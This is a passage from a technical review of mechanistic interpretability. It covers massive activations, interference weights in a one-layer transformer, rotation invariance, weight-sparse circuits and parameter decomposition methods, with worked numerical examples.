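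Removing DeepSeek-R1's ten super experts raised perplexity only from 3.33 to 5.18 but cut average accuracy on five reasoning tests from 75.6% to 1.8%, the reverse of the mismatch in OLMo-7B. The model repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Perplexity can stay low despite this failure because it measures how well the model predicts correct text, while a model writing a long solution has to build on its own mistakes.

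Removing the super experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B also reduced attention to the first token by about 90%, so the attention sinks largely disappeared. The sinks persisted when Yu and colleagues removed super weights, contrary to their expectation. The difference may be because removing the super experts eliminated the massive activations entirely, while removing Llama-7B's super weight left a quarter of the activation.

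Suppose the massive activation is 1,000 and all the other channels together have a length of 50. Cutting the activation to 250 lowers the cosine between the token's vector and the massive channel only from 0.999 to 0.981, so attention heads that respond to that direction can still detect it. But after normalisation, the other channels are about four times as large as before, which could disturb later layers even if the attention sinks remain.

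### How training creates them, and how to avoid them

The position of a massive activation depends largely on chance during training. McClendon and colleagues compared three copies of Pythia-410M, trained with different random seeds, and found that the three largest channels at the sink token were entirely different in each. In the copy they tracked during training, the final top three channels were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. The gap between these channels and the rest kept growing until the end of training, so dependence on only a few channels may develop gradually.

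Large values at the sink token reduce the gradient it receives during training. Gradients from many later tokens accumulate there because those tokens attend to it, and normalisation reduces the gradient in proportion to the token's overall size. Weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, counteracts the growth of these large values. When McClendon and colleagues trained with stronger weight decay, the massive activations peaked earlier and at a lower level.

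Language models can also learn to work without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed them by changing the normalisation, without making the models worse at predicting text. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that adding a gate after the attention calculation weakens massive activations in Pythia-410M and in a Qwen model with about a billion weights. Some recent large models use similar measures. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash have a trained bias that absorbs spare attention, and the developers of LongCat-Flash penalised massive activations during training.

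Partial weakening can be safer than removal in a model that has already learned to rely on these features. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that removing the attention sink consistently made performance worse, while moderately weakening it improved performance. A model trained without massive activations should have no super weights like those in Llama-7B, which create such activations. Zeroing its weights could still reveal other single points of failure, but the spike search would not.

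## Weights that have no effect and weights that do harm

Few weights matter as much as super weights. Removing some weights has no measurable effect, and removing others lowers the loss, as about a third of the removals did in Evci's digit classifier. It isn't obvious why either kind exists, since training adjusts every weight to reduce the loss.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic looked for an explanation in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They removed virtual weights rather than stored weights.

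### From 2.9 million parameters to 331 million virtual weights

Elhage and colleagues defined virtual weights as products of the matrices that one part of a transformer uses to write to the residual stream and another part uses to read from it. In this transformer, the token "IN" adds its own list of 256 numbers to the stream, and the output matrix has a list of 256 numbers for each possible next token. Multiplying the lists for "IN" and "utions" entry by entry and adding up the products gives the virtual weight from "IN" to "utions", which is the amount that "IN" adds directly to the logit of "utions". This amount is the same in every context because the model has no normalisation layers.

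The hidden units of the feedforward layer tend to respond to several unrelated things. Turner and colleagues therefore trained a transcoder, a wider substitute for the layer whose 4,096 units, called features, are easier to interpret. The transcoder does not reproduce the layer exactly, so they add its error back at each token, which makes the expanded model's outputs identical to the original's. The model has 4,096 input tokens, 1,024 positions and four attention heads.

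| Virtual weights | Number (millions) |
|---|---|
| Current token or position → logit | 21.0 |
| Current token or position → feature | 21.0 |
| Feature → logit | 16.8 |
| Earlier token or position → logit, through an attention head | 83.9 |
| Earlier token or position → feature, through an attention head | 83.9 |
| Pair of tokens or positions → attention score | 104.9 |
| Total | 331.4 |

### Why virtual weights interfere

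Training adjusts only 2.9 million numbers, so it can't set 331 million independently. Suppose a smaller network has to copy three inputs to three ReLU outputs, but can pass only two numbers between them. It can assign the inputs three directions in a plane, 120° apart, and read each output along the matching direction. The virtual weight from each input to its own output is then 1, and the weight to each of the other outputs is cos 120°, or −0.5.

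With only the first input on, the outputs are 1, 0 and 0, because the ReLU units turn the two values of −0.5 into zero. With the first two inputs on, the outputs are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 instead of 1, 1 and 0. The weights of −0.5 cause this error and serve no purpose. If the inputs rarely occur together, though, an occasional error does less harm than leaving out one of the three inputs altogether.

Setting the virtual weight from input 1 to output 2 to zero would correct the second output when both inputs are on, and it would never make an output worse. But no choice of stored weights can produce this change, because the edited table of virtual weights has rank 3, and a table whose connections all pass through two numbers has rank at most 2.

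The same obstacle exists in the transformer. Removing only the virtual weight from "IN" to "utions" would generally require a 257th channel in the residual stream. Zeroing one stored number in the list for "IN" changes about 82,000 virtual weights. An experimenter can remove a single virtual weight during a run by subtracting its contribution from whatever it feeds, but this is not equivalent to editing any single original parameter.

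Turner and colleagues use the term interference weights for virtual weights between interpretable parts of a model that are irrelevant or harmful to its behaviour. Overlap between directions is not always harmful. Chris Olah remarked in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) that weights seem able to interfere constructively. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that strongly correlated features can also interfere constructively, because each reinforces the other's signal. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a particular virtual weight helps.

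### Effectiveness and helpfulness

The first of Turner and colleagues' two measures, effectiveness, is an estimate of how much removing a virtual weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. Let a be the list of the weight's contributions to all the logits on one input, and p the model's probabilities for the next token. Then

effectiveness = ½ · average over inputs of Var_p(a)

where Var_p(a) is the variance of the contributions, with each token counted in proportion to its probability. This is a second-order estimate of the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the weight, and it descends from the saliency score of Optimal Brain Damage. For a virtual weight w that feeds a single logit j, with source activation s, it becomes

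effectiveness = ½w² · average of s²p_j(1 − p_j)

A large weight can therefore score very low if its target is always improbable when its source is active. When s is 1, a weight of 4 to a token with a probability of one in a million scores 0.000008, while a weight of 0.5 to a token with a probability of one half scores 0.031. The exact KL divergences are 0.000003 and 0.031, so the estimate is too high for the large weight but ranks the two correctly.

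The average in the second formula doesn't contain w, so one pass through the text gives the scores of all the weights that feed logits. Turner and colleagues used about 537 million tokens. For weights that feed features, they recalculated the feature's activation without the weight, because a score based on the slope alone would be zero for any weight that keeps a feature switched off.

Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed. It is positive if the weight helps and negative if it harms. For a weight that feeds logit j, the rise on one input is exactly

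log(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + (sw if j is the correct next token, otherwise 0)

For other kinds of weight, there is no such shortcut, and measuring helpfulness requires much more computation.

### The weight from "IN" to "utions"

The transformer can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, a neurotransmitter, by correctly predicting "E" after the token "IN", although none of the three routes to the output ranks "E" first. The direct route from the current token and position gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention layer to "ely" and the feedforward layer to "ATION". The transformer predicts "E" because all three routes give it a fairly high score.

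The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any logit goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The second term in the formula for helpfulness is therefore always zero. The first term is negative whenever "IN" is the current token, because the weight is positive. Removing the weight slightly lowers the loss each time "IN" appears, so the weight is harmful. Turner and colleagues believe it is the first interference weight identified in a trained transformer by its effect on the training loss.

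The harm is small because other routes lower the logit of "utions". The most effective weights from "IN" are about a thousand times as effective as this one. Ranking by effectiveness instead of size removes "utions" from the top of the list and puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other upper-case continuations.

Large weights are sometimes helpful, as in a feature that responds to Chinese text, whose largest virtual weights point to a Chinese full stop and to fragments of Chinese characters. Ranking by effectiveness does not always separate helpful weights from harmful ones. For a feature that responds to the ends of French words, the largest weights point to Arabic script. The ranking moves these down, but some of the most harmful weights remain mixed in with the helpful ones.

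Attention can also cancel the effect of large virtual weights. One feature is strongly active only on line breaks, mostly in blocks of computer code, yet the largest positive weights into it come from positions in the text. The same positions also affect the feature through attention, in almost exactly the opposite way. The sum of the two effects is nearly constant and never supplies more than about 30% of the input needed to activate the feature.

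The weights that matter most for this feature come from the line break and other whitespace tokens, and they are mostly negative. Attention provides a similar signal at all of these tokens when the surrounding text is the right kind of code. The negative weights keep the feature off at the other whitespace tokens.

### How much text the sign of an effect requires

A typical virtual weight helps on some tokens and harms on others. Turner and colleagues divided the text into batches of 16,384 tokens and found that the effect of a single weight usually varied widely, positive in some batches and negative in others, even when the average was clearly positive.

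The formula for helpfulness shows why so much text is needed. Suppose a virtual weight adds 2 to the logit of a token that the model gives a probability of 0.001. The weight lowers the loss by about 2 nats when that token comes next and raises it by about 0.0009 nats when any other token does. Its average effect on the loss is therefore zero if the token comes next once in roughly 2,300 uses.

If the source token makes up one in 10,000 tokens of text, it appears 100,000 times in a billion tokens, and at the break-even rate the favoured token follows it about 43 times. That count varies by 6 or 7 by chance, so even a billion tokens would be enough to determine the sign of the weight's effect only if the true rate were about 30% above or below break-even.

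Turner and colleagues used a billion tokens for their random sample of weights, about ten times as much text as the model had seen in training, but the effects they were measuring are tiny. Training lowered the loss by 4.94 nats compared with guessing uniformly, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ nats per virtual weight on average. That is far below the noise floor of about 10⁻⁶ nats in the removals by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim.

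Turner and colleagues also classified each weight by whether its whole confidence interval lay above or below a chosen minimum effect, to set aside effects that were statistically significant but negligible.

### Helpful and harmful weights across the model

In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, about 40% had negative average helpfulness, and 12.7% were dead, meaning they had no effect. Many of the positive and negative averages were too close to zero for their sign to be certain. The positive averages added up to 13 times the total of the negative ones in magnitude.

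A weight's size was a poor predictor of whether it was helpful, since helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Effectiveness was a better predictor at the extremes. Turner and colleagues drew a second sample of 1,111 weights that included more highly effective ones. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss, the moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In each of the six families, the most effective helpful weight scored at least ten times as high as any harmful one.

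They also removed virtual weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The original loss was 3.38 nats.

| Share of virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

If nearly half of all virtual weights are helpful, then removing 70% of them must remove more than a third of the helpful ones, yet this barely harms the model. The model was much worse when only 1% of the virtual weights remained, which is about as many as the original model has parameters. Removing the smallest weights first did more damage than this method at every level of removal.

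The remaining model is still too large to read. Based on the random sample, the most helpful 2.4% of virtual weights account for an estimated 90% of total positive helpfulness, and the most helpful 13.6% account for 99%. That is about 8 million and 45 million weights, compared with 2.9 million parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better score would not reduce these numbers much, because the model is being described in terms of individual tokens and features. It might need far fewer weights if it were described in terms of, for example, languages or parts of speech. Some of the transcoder's features also still respond to several things, and the attention heads probably do too.

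### Why training leaves harmful weights in place

Turner and colleagues explain harmful weights as a side effect of fitting many useful connections through a narrow residual stream. Training strongly pushes the most influential weights to be helpful but does little to correct weights that barely affect the output. It also can't correct them separately. For example, reducing the virtual weight from "IN" to "utions" means changing one of the two lists of numbers that produce it. Each list also determines thousands of other virtual weights, so the change helps overall only if the gain exceeds the damage to those weights.

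A harmful weight here is one that raises the average loss over all text. Ahmad and colleagues, who masked harmful units to repair image classifiers, instead defined harm by the score of a single class.

Some of the harmful weights may remain because training stopped while the transformer's loss was still falling. Unfinished training probably doesn't explain all of them, because *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) found that interference weights persisted in small networks trained until the loss stopped improving.

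A weight that has no effect or does harm on ordinary text may still matter on other inputs. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights contribute to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. They think researchers can probably ignore interference weights when studying whether a model's goals are safe, but they are not fully convinced.

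### A toy model with known connections

In a real language model, nobody knows which connections training would have produced without the narrow stream. Olah and colleagues therefore built a case in which they knew the right answer. They generated data from the rule

y = ReLU(Ax + v)

where x and y each have 128 entries, v is −0.1 throughout, and A is a table of connections with only about 200 nonzero entries. They then trained a network to reproduce y from x while passing the information through only 16 numbers. This gives 16,384 virtual weights, of which only about 200 correspond to real connections.

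They trained a second network from a different random starting point and compared the two. In the simplest version, where the network only had to copy its input, the real connections were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In the version with A, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding small weights would not have separated the two kinds.

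Olah and colleagues considered two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between the virtual weight and the ideal weight that the network would have without the bottleneck. The second, which Turner and colleagues later adopted, depends on how removing the weight changes the loss. The definitions can disagree. If the ideal weight is 0.5 and the virtual weight is only 0.3, the missing 0.2 is interference under the first definition, but the whole weight is real under the second because removing it increases the loss.

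Both definitions take too much computation to apply to every virtual weight in a large model. Olah and colleagues tested substitutes that need less, such as multiplying each virtual weight by a measure of how often or how strongly its source and target are active together. These substitutes looked promising for keeping the weights with the largest effects on the loss, rather than for identifying every real one. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, Anthropic's researchers found many virtual weights whose source and target were never active together in millions of tokens, but they did not test whether removing such weights changes the loss.

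### Removing many virtual weights together

Helpfulness measures the effect of removing one weight at a time, and the effect of removing several together may not equal the sum of their individual effects. Turner and colleagues could not feasibly measure the helpfulness of all 331 million virtual weights, so they did not test whether removing all the harmful ones together would improve the transformer.

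In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on their own version of the toy model. They kept the first of its two matrices fixed during training because this reproduced the original findings most reliably. They then trained a score for each virtual weight instead of removing weights one at a time. At every training step they chose at random how many weights to keep, weakened the lowest-scoring ones, and adjusted the scores to reduce the loss, so the scores reflected how the weights acted in combination.

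When they removed virtual weights in the resulting order, the loss fell below that of the intact network. Some of the interference weights were therefore harmful as a group as well as individually. Their network had 16,384 virtual weights, and the one-layer transformer has about 20,000 times as many.

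## Whether a single matrix entry is the right thing to remove

Rotating a transformer's residual stream changes almost every weight in the matrices that read from it and write to it, but leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Virtual weights, which are products of these write and read matrices, also keep their values because the rotations cancel. However, the rotation changes the effect of removing a single stored weight, which is the main objection to treating one matrix entry as a part of the model's mechanism.

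### One function, two sets of weights

To rotate the stream, multiply every list of numbers in it by a rotation matrix R. A matrix W that writes to the stream becomes RW, and a matrix V that reads from it becomes VRᵀ. Since Rᵀ undoes R,

VRᵀ · RW = VW

Root-mean-square normalisation doesn't interfere, because a rotation preserves the length of the list. (If the normalisation layer also scales each channel separately, those factors first have to move into the next matrix.)

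Suppose a unit with an activation of 1 writes to a two-channel stream through the weights 5 and 0, and an output reads the stream through the weights 1 and 2. The output is 5·1 + 0·2 = 5. If the stream is rotated so that (1, 0) becomes (0.6, 0.8), the writing weights become 3 and 4 and the reading weights become −1 and 2, but the output is still 3·(−1) + 4·2 = 5.

| Change | Output in the first coordinates | Output in the rotated coordinates |
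|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Remove the first writing weight | 0 | 8 |
| Remove the second writing weight | 5 | −3 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |

In the first version, one weight supplies the whole output and the other does nothing. In the rotated version, removing the first weight raises the output, and removing the second reverses the output's sign. All of these measurements are correct, but they describe how each version stores the function. Both versions compute the same function, so neither is preferable on that basis. A stream with 4,096 channels can rotate in more than eight million independent ways.

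The last row is the same in both columns because removing both weights sets the unit's entire output to zero, and rotating a vector of zeros doesn't change it.

### Where the coordinates are not arbitrary

The hidden units of a feedforward layer don't have this freedom, because the activation function acts on each of them separately. Suppose two ReLU units receive the sums 2 and −1, so their activations are 2 and 0. Rotating the sums by 90° gives 1 and 2, which ReLU doesn't change. Rotating back then gives 2 and −1 instead of 2 and 0, so the layer computes a different function. Reordering the units and rescaling them as described earlier are generally the only changes to the hidden coordinates that preserve the function.

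A feedforward weight therefore has one fixed end, at a hidden unit, and one movable end, at a channel of the residual stream.

Even in the residual stream, trained models don't use all directions equally. Llama-7B's super weight sends one enormous value into one channel. If that value were 1,000, a random rotation of the stream would spread it over all 4,096 channels, with a typical size of about 16 in each. The rotated model would produce the same text, but it would probably have no super weight, because zeroing any one entry would do little. Training may favour particular channels because the usual optimisers scale each entry's step separately, so the choice of coordinates affects training even though it doesn't affect what the finished model computes.

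Several studies from 2026 defend the hidden unit as a natural part to study. Many researchers had given up on units because a single one often responds to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few units packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. The usual remedy was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations using a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feedforward units give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders.

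In October 2026, Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the image classifier that supplied much of the early evidence. Almost none of the units in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were when the architecture included later improvements and the size and training data stayed the same.

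In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what units write as well as what activates them. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password cracker John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and promotes the name "John" for both. In the cases they sampled, a unit added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), a companion piece, they found that adding the output lists of selected units to the stream steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

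How few units a model needs is less clear. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes units as sparse and predictable. In its test on a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 hidden units in the selected experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), reports how many units 23 open models need if the loss may rise by the same amount. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold.

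This work supports removing whole units more than removing single entries. A hidden unit in Llama-3.1-8B has 12,288 weights, in two lists of input weights and one list of output weights. If the unit's meaning lies in the whole output list, a single entry is only that list's component along one channel.

### Training a model to have few weights

One response is to train models whose coordinates are meaningful. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of every matrix and zeroed the others. They gradually lowered the share they kept, usually over the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

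This gives the stream preferred coordinates because a rotation generally makes zero weights nonzero. In the two-channel example, the first version needs one nonzero writing weight and the rotated version needs two, so a limit on nonzero weights favours the first. Gao and colleagues also chose root-mean-square normalisation over the older LayerNorm, which subtracts the channels' average from each channel and would turn a zero channel into a nonzero one.

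They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks that each offer a choice between two next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, meaning a set of nodes and connections that can do the task without the rest of the model. A node is a hidden unit, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one channel of the stream. A connection is one nonzero weight. The search works as follows:

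1. Give every node a switch, which stays the same for all prompts and positions.
2. When a switch is off, freeze the node at its average activation over the training data.
3. Adjust all the switches together to lower the sum of the task loss and a penalty on the number of nodes left on. An on/off switch has no useful gradient, so the search substitutes the gradient of a smooth curve.
4. Keep the smallest set of nodes that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

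The resulting circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model with the same loss on the training data. Ablating everything outside a circuit left the task loss at its target, and ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. In the first feedforward layer, one hidden unit detects the opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first unit's signal to locate the mark and copies the second unit's signal to the end of the string. The two units and the two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, of which the circuit uses nine.

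Gao and colleagues also tested an explanation on new inputs, which is a harder test than ablation. The explanation was that one model decides how many brackets to close by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. If so, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

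Individual weights are also easier to describe in sparse models. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) used a language model to write a short description of when each weight matters, then tested the descriptions on new data. The descriptions passed for 17% to 35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5% to 9% in two ordinary ones. Even in models built to be interpretable, this method found no short description that passed for most nonzero weights.

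Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models. They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small layers translating between them. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became more likely to choose the other mark. They call these results preliminary.

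### Small circuits that the model does not use

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the result was weaker on the third. But the circuits often did not work the way the model did.

One test used a nonsensical task. After a prompt such as "when rita went to the woods," the correct next word was "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "she" or "he", needed a circuit of about 10 nodes.

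A search over which nodes to delete can produce behaviour like this. Suppose one node raises the logit of "when" by 2 after female names, and another lowers it by 2. They cancel in the original model, so deleting only the second creates a preference for "when" after female names that the original model didn't have. Among thousands of nodes, there are many such combinations.

Drori found three other problems:

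- In the original model, an attention head picked out the name in the sentence. In the circuit, the same head spread its attention evenly over all the words.
- Some nodes changed their roles. One was positive for male names in the original model and negative for female names in the circuit.
- Circuits failed on slightly different prompts. The model had to choose "him" or "her" for the first of two people, and the search used only prompts where the two had opposite genders. In 77 of 100 searches, the circuit reached the target loss, but many of these circuits had learned to choose the opposite of the second person's gender. When both people had the same gender, they gave the correct word a probability near zero, while the original model gave it 0.81 on average.

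Normalisation may explain part of this. Deleting most nodes shrinks the residual stream, so the last normalisation layer amplifies whatever remains, and a weak signal can then determine the answer. Holding the normalisation factors at their original values made the circuits much larger, and made them generalise better in one model but worse in another.

Drori set deleted nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages. Zeroing gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects that averages would have given more faithful circuits, with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The results therefore count against this way of searching for circuits, but Drori does not take them as evidence against sparse training. A researcher in parameter decomposition replied that the same thing happens there, and that the remedy is to have an adversary choose which unwanted nodes to delete, so as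 to do the most damage, instead of deleting them all at once.

### Splitting a matrix into components

Parameter decomposition leaves the trained model as it is and looks for better parts to remove. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Component c reads the input along the direction v_c and writes along the direction u_c. Rotating the stream rotates these directions too, so removing a component has the same effect in every coordinate system. A single matrix entry is the special case of a component that reads exactly one channel or unit and writes to one other.

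A matrix can be split into rank-one parts in infinitely many ways, so parameter decomposition looks for components that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with only a few of them mattering on any one input.

The first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered on a given input. It kept the k highest-scoring components, ran the network again with only those, and trained them to reproduce the original output. Bushnaq and colleagues, who replaced the method in June 2025, list three weaknesses: each component took as much memory as the whole network, the method worked only when the researcher guessed k well, and gradient estimates of the effect of removal are often wrong.

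Their replacement, stochastic parameter decomposition, uses the rank-one form above and estimates importance by ablation. On each input, every component gets a causal importance g between 0 and 1. One round of training goes like this:

1. Run the original model on an input and save its output.
2. Let a helper network predict g for every component.
3. For each component, draw a random number r between 0 and 1, and compute the mask m = g + (1 − g)r.
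4. Multiply each component by its mask and add them up to get altered weight matrices.
5. Run the altered model and measure how far its output is from the saved one.
6. Adjust the components and the helper to reduce this difference, while a penalty pushes every g towards zero.

The mask β is the fraction of a whole component that is kept, and it can take any value from g to 1. If g is 1, the component has to stay intact, and if g is 0, it can be partly or entirely removed. The output should be the same for every allowed value of β, so the component's response curve has to be flat from β = 1 down to β = g.

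The output also has to stay constant when other components shrink at the same time. For two components, this means it must be constant over a rectangle of β values, not just along two of its edges. To show how strict this requirement is, the table treats the weights in the report's earlier examples as components and gives the lowest importances that meet it if the output may not change at all.

| Response | Lowest importance that passes |
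|---|---|
| Unused: output does not depend on β | 0 |
| Saturation: 1 − ReLU(1 − 2β) | 0.5 |
| V shape: distance between 2β and 1 | 1 |
| Redundant pair: min(1, β₁ + β₂) | any two values that add up to 1 |
| Cancelling pair: 1 + β₁ − β₂ | 1 for both |

The V shape and the cancelling pair would both pass a test that only removed everything at once. The method handles the redundant pair less well. The penalty on importance is the sum of gᵖ, and in the later language-model work p falls to 0.4 by the end of training. At that value, importances of 1 and 0 give a penalty of 1, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 1.52. Training therefore favours assigning full importance to one component and none to the other, although the network can do without either one.

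Bushnaq and colleagues tested the stochastic method on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. It recovered all of them, including in two cases that the attribution-based method could hardly handle.

### Letting an adversary choose the masks

Random sampling rarely finds the most damaging masks. If 20 unimportant components all have to drop below a tenth of their strength to cause damage, a random mask does this once in 10²⁰ draws. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added masks chosen by gradient ascent to change the output as much as possible. They call this version adversarial parameter decomposition.

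Without such a condition, a decomposition could be a lookup table. It could contain one component for each training text, tuned to give the right output on that text, with all the others labeled unimportant there. Switching off the unimportant components would reproduce the model perfectly without explaining how it works. If those components may stay partly on, they spoil the output and reveal the flaw. The condition also allows researchers to combine explanations. If one set of components explains the output on one text and a second set explains the output on another, the two sets together should work on both.

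However, the test is too strict if the adversary has complete freedom. Suppose 10,000 inactive components each add 0.01 or −0.01 to a logit. Their sum is typically about 1 in either direction, but an adversary that removes only the negative ones leaves a total of about 50. In their evaluations, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same choices for a whole batch of texts, so that it can't exploit the noise on each text. They have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough.

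They applied the method to the 24 attention and feedforward matrices of their four-layer language model. They allowed 38,912 components, of which about 10,000 were used and an average of 205 mattered at each position in a text. Those 205 contain at most about 800,000 numbers, compared with 28 million in the matrices. This reduction applies only to individual positions, since all the components used contain between 15 and 38 million numbers together.

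The number of components in use also seems to depend more on the model than on the settings. When the number allowed ranged from half to four times the original, between 6,500 and 7,000 were in use each time, using a slightly different way of counting. In transcoders, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to the number allowed.

Many components had recognisable roles. One responded to the word "it", and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "or". In the attention layer they examined most closely, query and key components were spread over several heads, so removing one head there would disrupt several mechanisms at once.

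Removing components from the original model confirmed some of these roles. On a text with an unclosed angle bracket, the model gave the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing one feedforward component lowered this to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the circuit behind this prediction by completely deleting everything else, and found one with only 14 components. This circuit failed when an adversary chose the masks. Drori found the same problem in sparse models.

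The decomposition is still far from exact. With random masks, the altered model predicts text about as well as the original did after 27% of its training. With every unimportant component completely removed, it does about as well as the original did after 12%. Twenty steps of adversarial search gave a KL divergence of only 0.83, but 160 steps caused the severe damage described earlier, so the region that the method requires to be flat contains points where the model performs very badly.

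One component was active at the start of emoticons. Changing its output made the model finish them as surprised faces, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects.

The helper network has about 540 million parameters, based on its published dimensions, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It processed about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model. The helper alone took about twice as much computation as training the original model, based on a rough count of operations.

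### Whether the method works on larger models

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) object that researchers had demonstrated adversarial decomposition only on a four-layer model. They trained adversarial decomposition on one matrix from each of three larger models and compared it with their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition.

Their method ties each component to a feature of the activations. A sparse encoder picks out an average of 32 features at each token, and each feature switches one component fully on or off. Training requires the features to reconstruct the activations and the active components to reproduce the matrix's output. The adversarial method instead learns from the model's final output, so its training signal must pass back through all the later layers. Cao and colleagues think this is why it struggles in deep models.

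Two tests compare the methods. In the first, a language model has to pick out the text that doesn't belong from a set of five, where the other four all activate the same component. Guessing scores 0.20. The second test removes the components that most affect a chosen feature and measures how well the damage stays confined to that feature, relative to removing random components. A ratio of 1 is no better than random.

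| Model and matrix | Odd one out: adversarial | Odd one out: activation-supported | Editing ratio: adversarial | Editing ratio: activation-supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, feedforward | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, feedforward | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B, attention output | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.9 | 6.7 |

On the two larger models, the adversarial components were no easier to recognise than random sets of texts. Ignoring components with low importance, as Bushnaq and colleagues recommend, hardly helped. Adding the local training signal to the adversarial method raised its odd-one-out scores by only 0.02 to 0.06, so the distance to the final output can't be the whole explanation.

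Some of the gap may come from tuning. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that several settings need adjusting for every new model, and Cao and colleagues ran a rival method on one matrix at a time. But nobody has shown the adversarial method succeeding at this scale.

Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 attention and feedforward matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components. On the task of naming the recipient of a gift, they found a query component and a key component in one head that direct its attention to the repeated name. Removing both from the stored weights largely suppressed that attention. Together, the 442,368 components contain about a billion numbers, twelve times as many as the original matrices.

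Cao and colleagues' tests measure whether components are recognisable and whether edits stay local, but not whether the inactive components are unimportant. The method only switches those components off completely. They left out the requirement that the output be preserved under other combinations of removals, because adding it gave mixed or worse results. A decomposition could therefore do well in both columns of the table even if some of its accuracy depends on removals whose effects cancel out. Running the adversarial search on their GPT-2 components would show how much of the accuracy depends on this cancellation.
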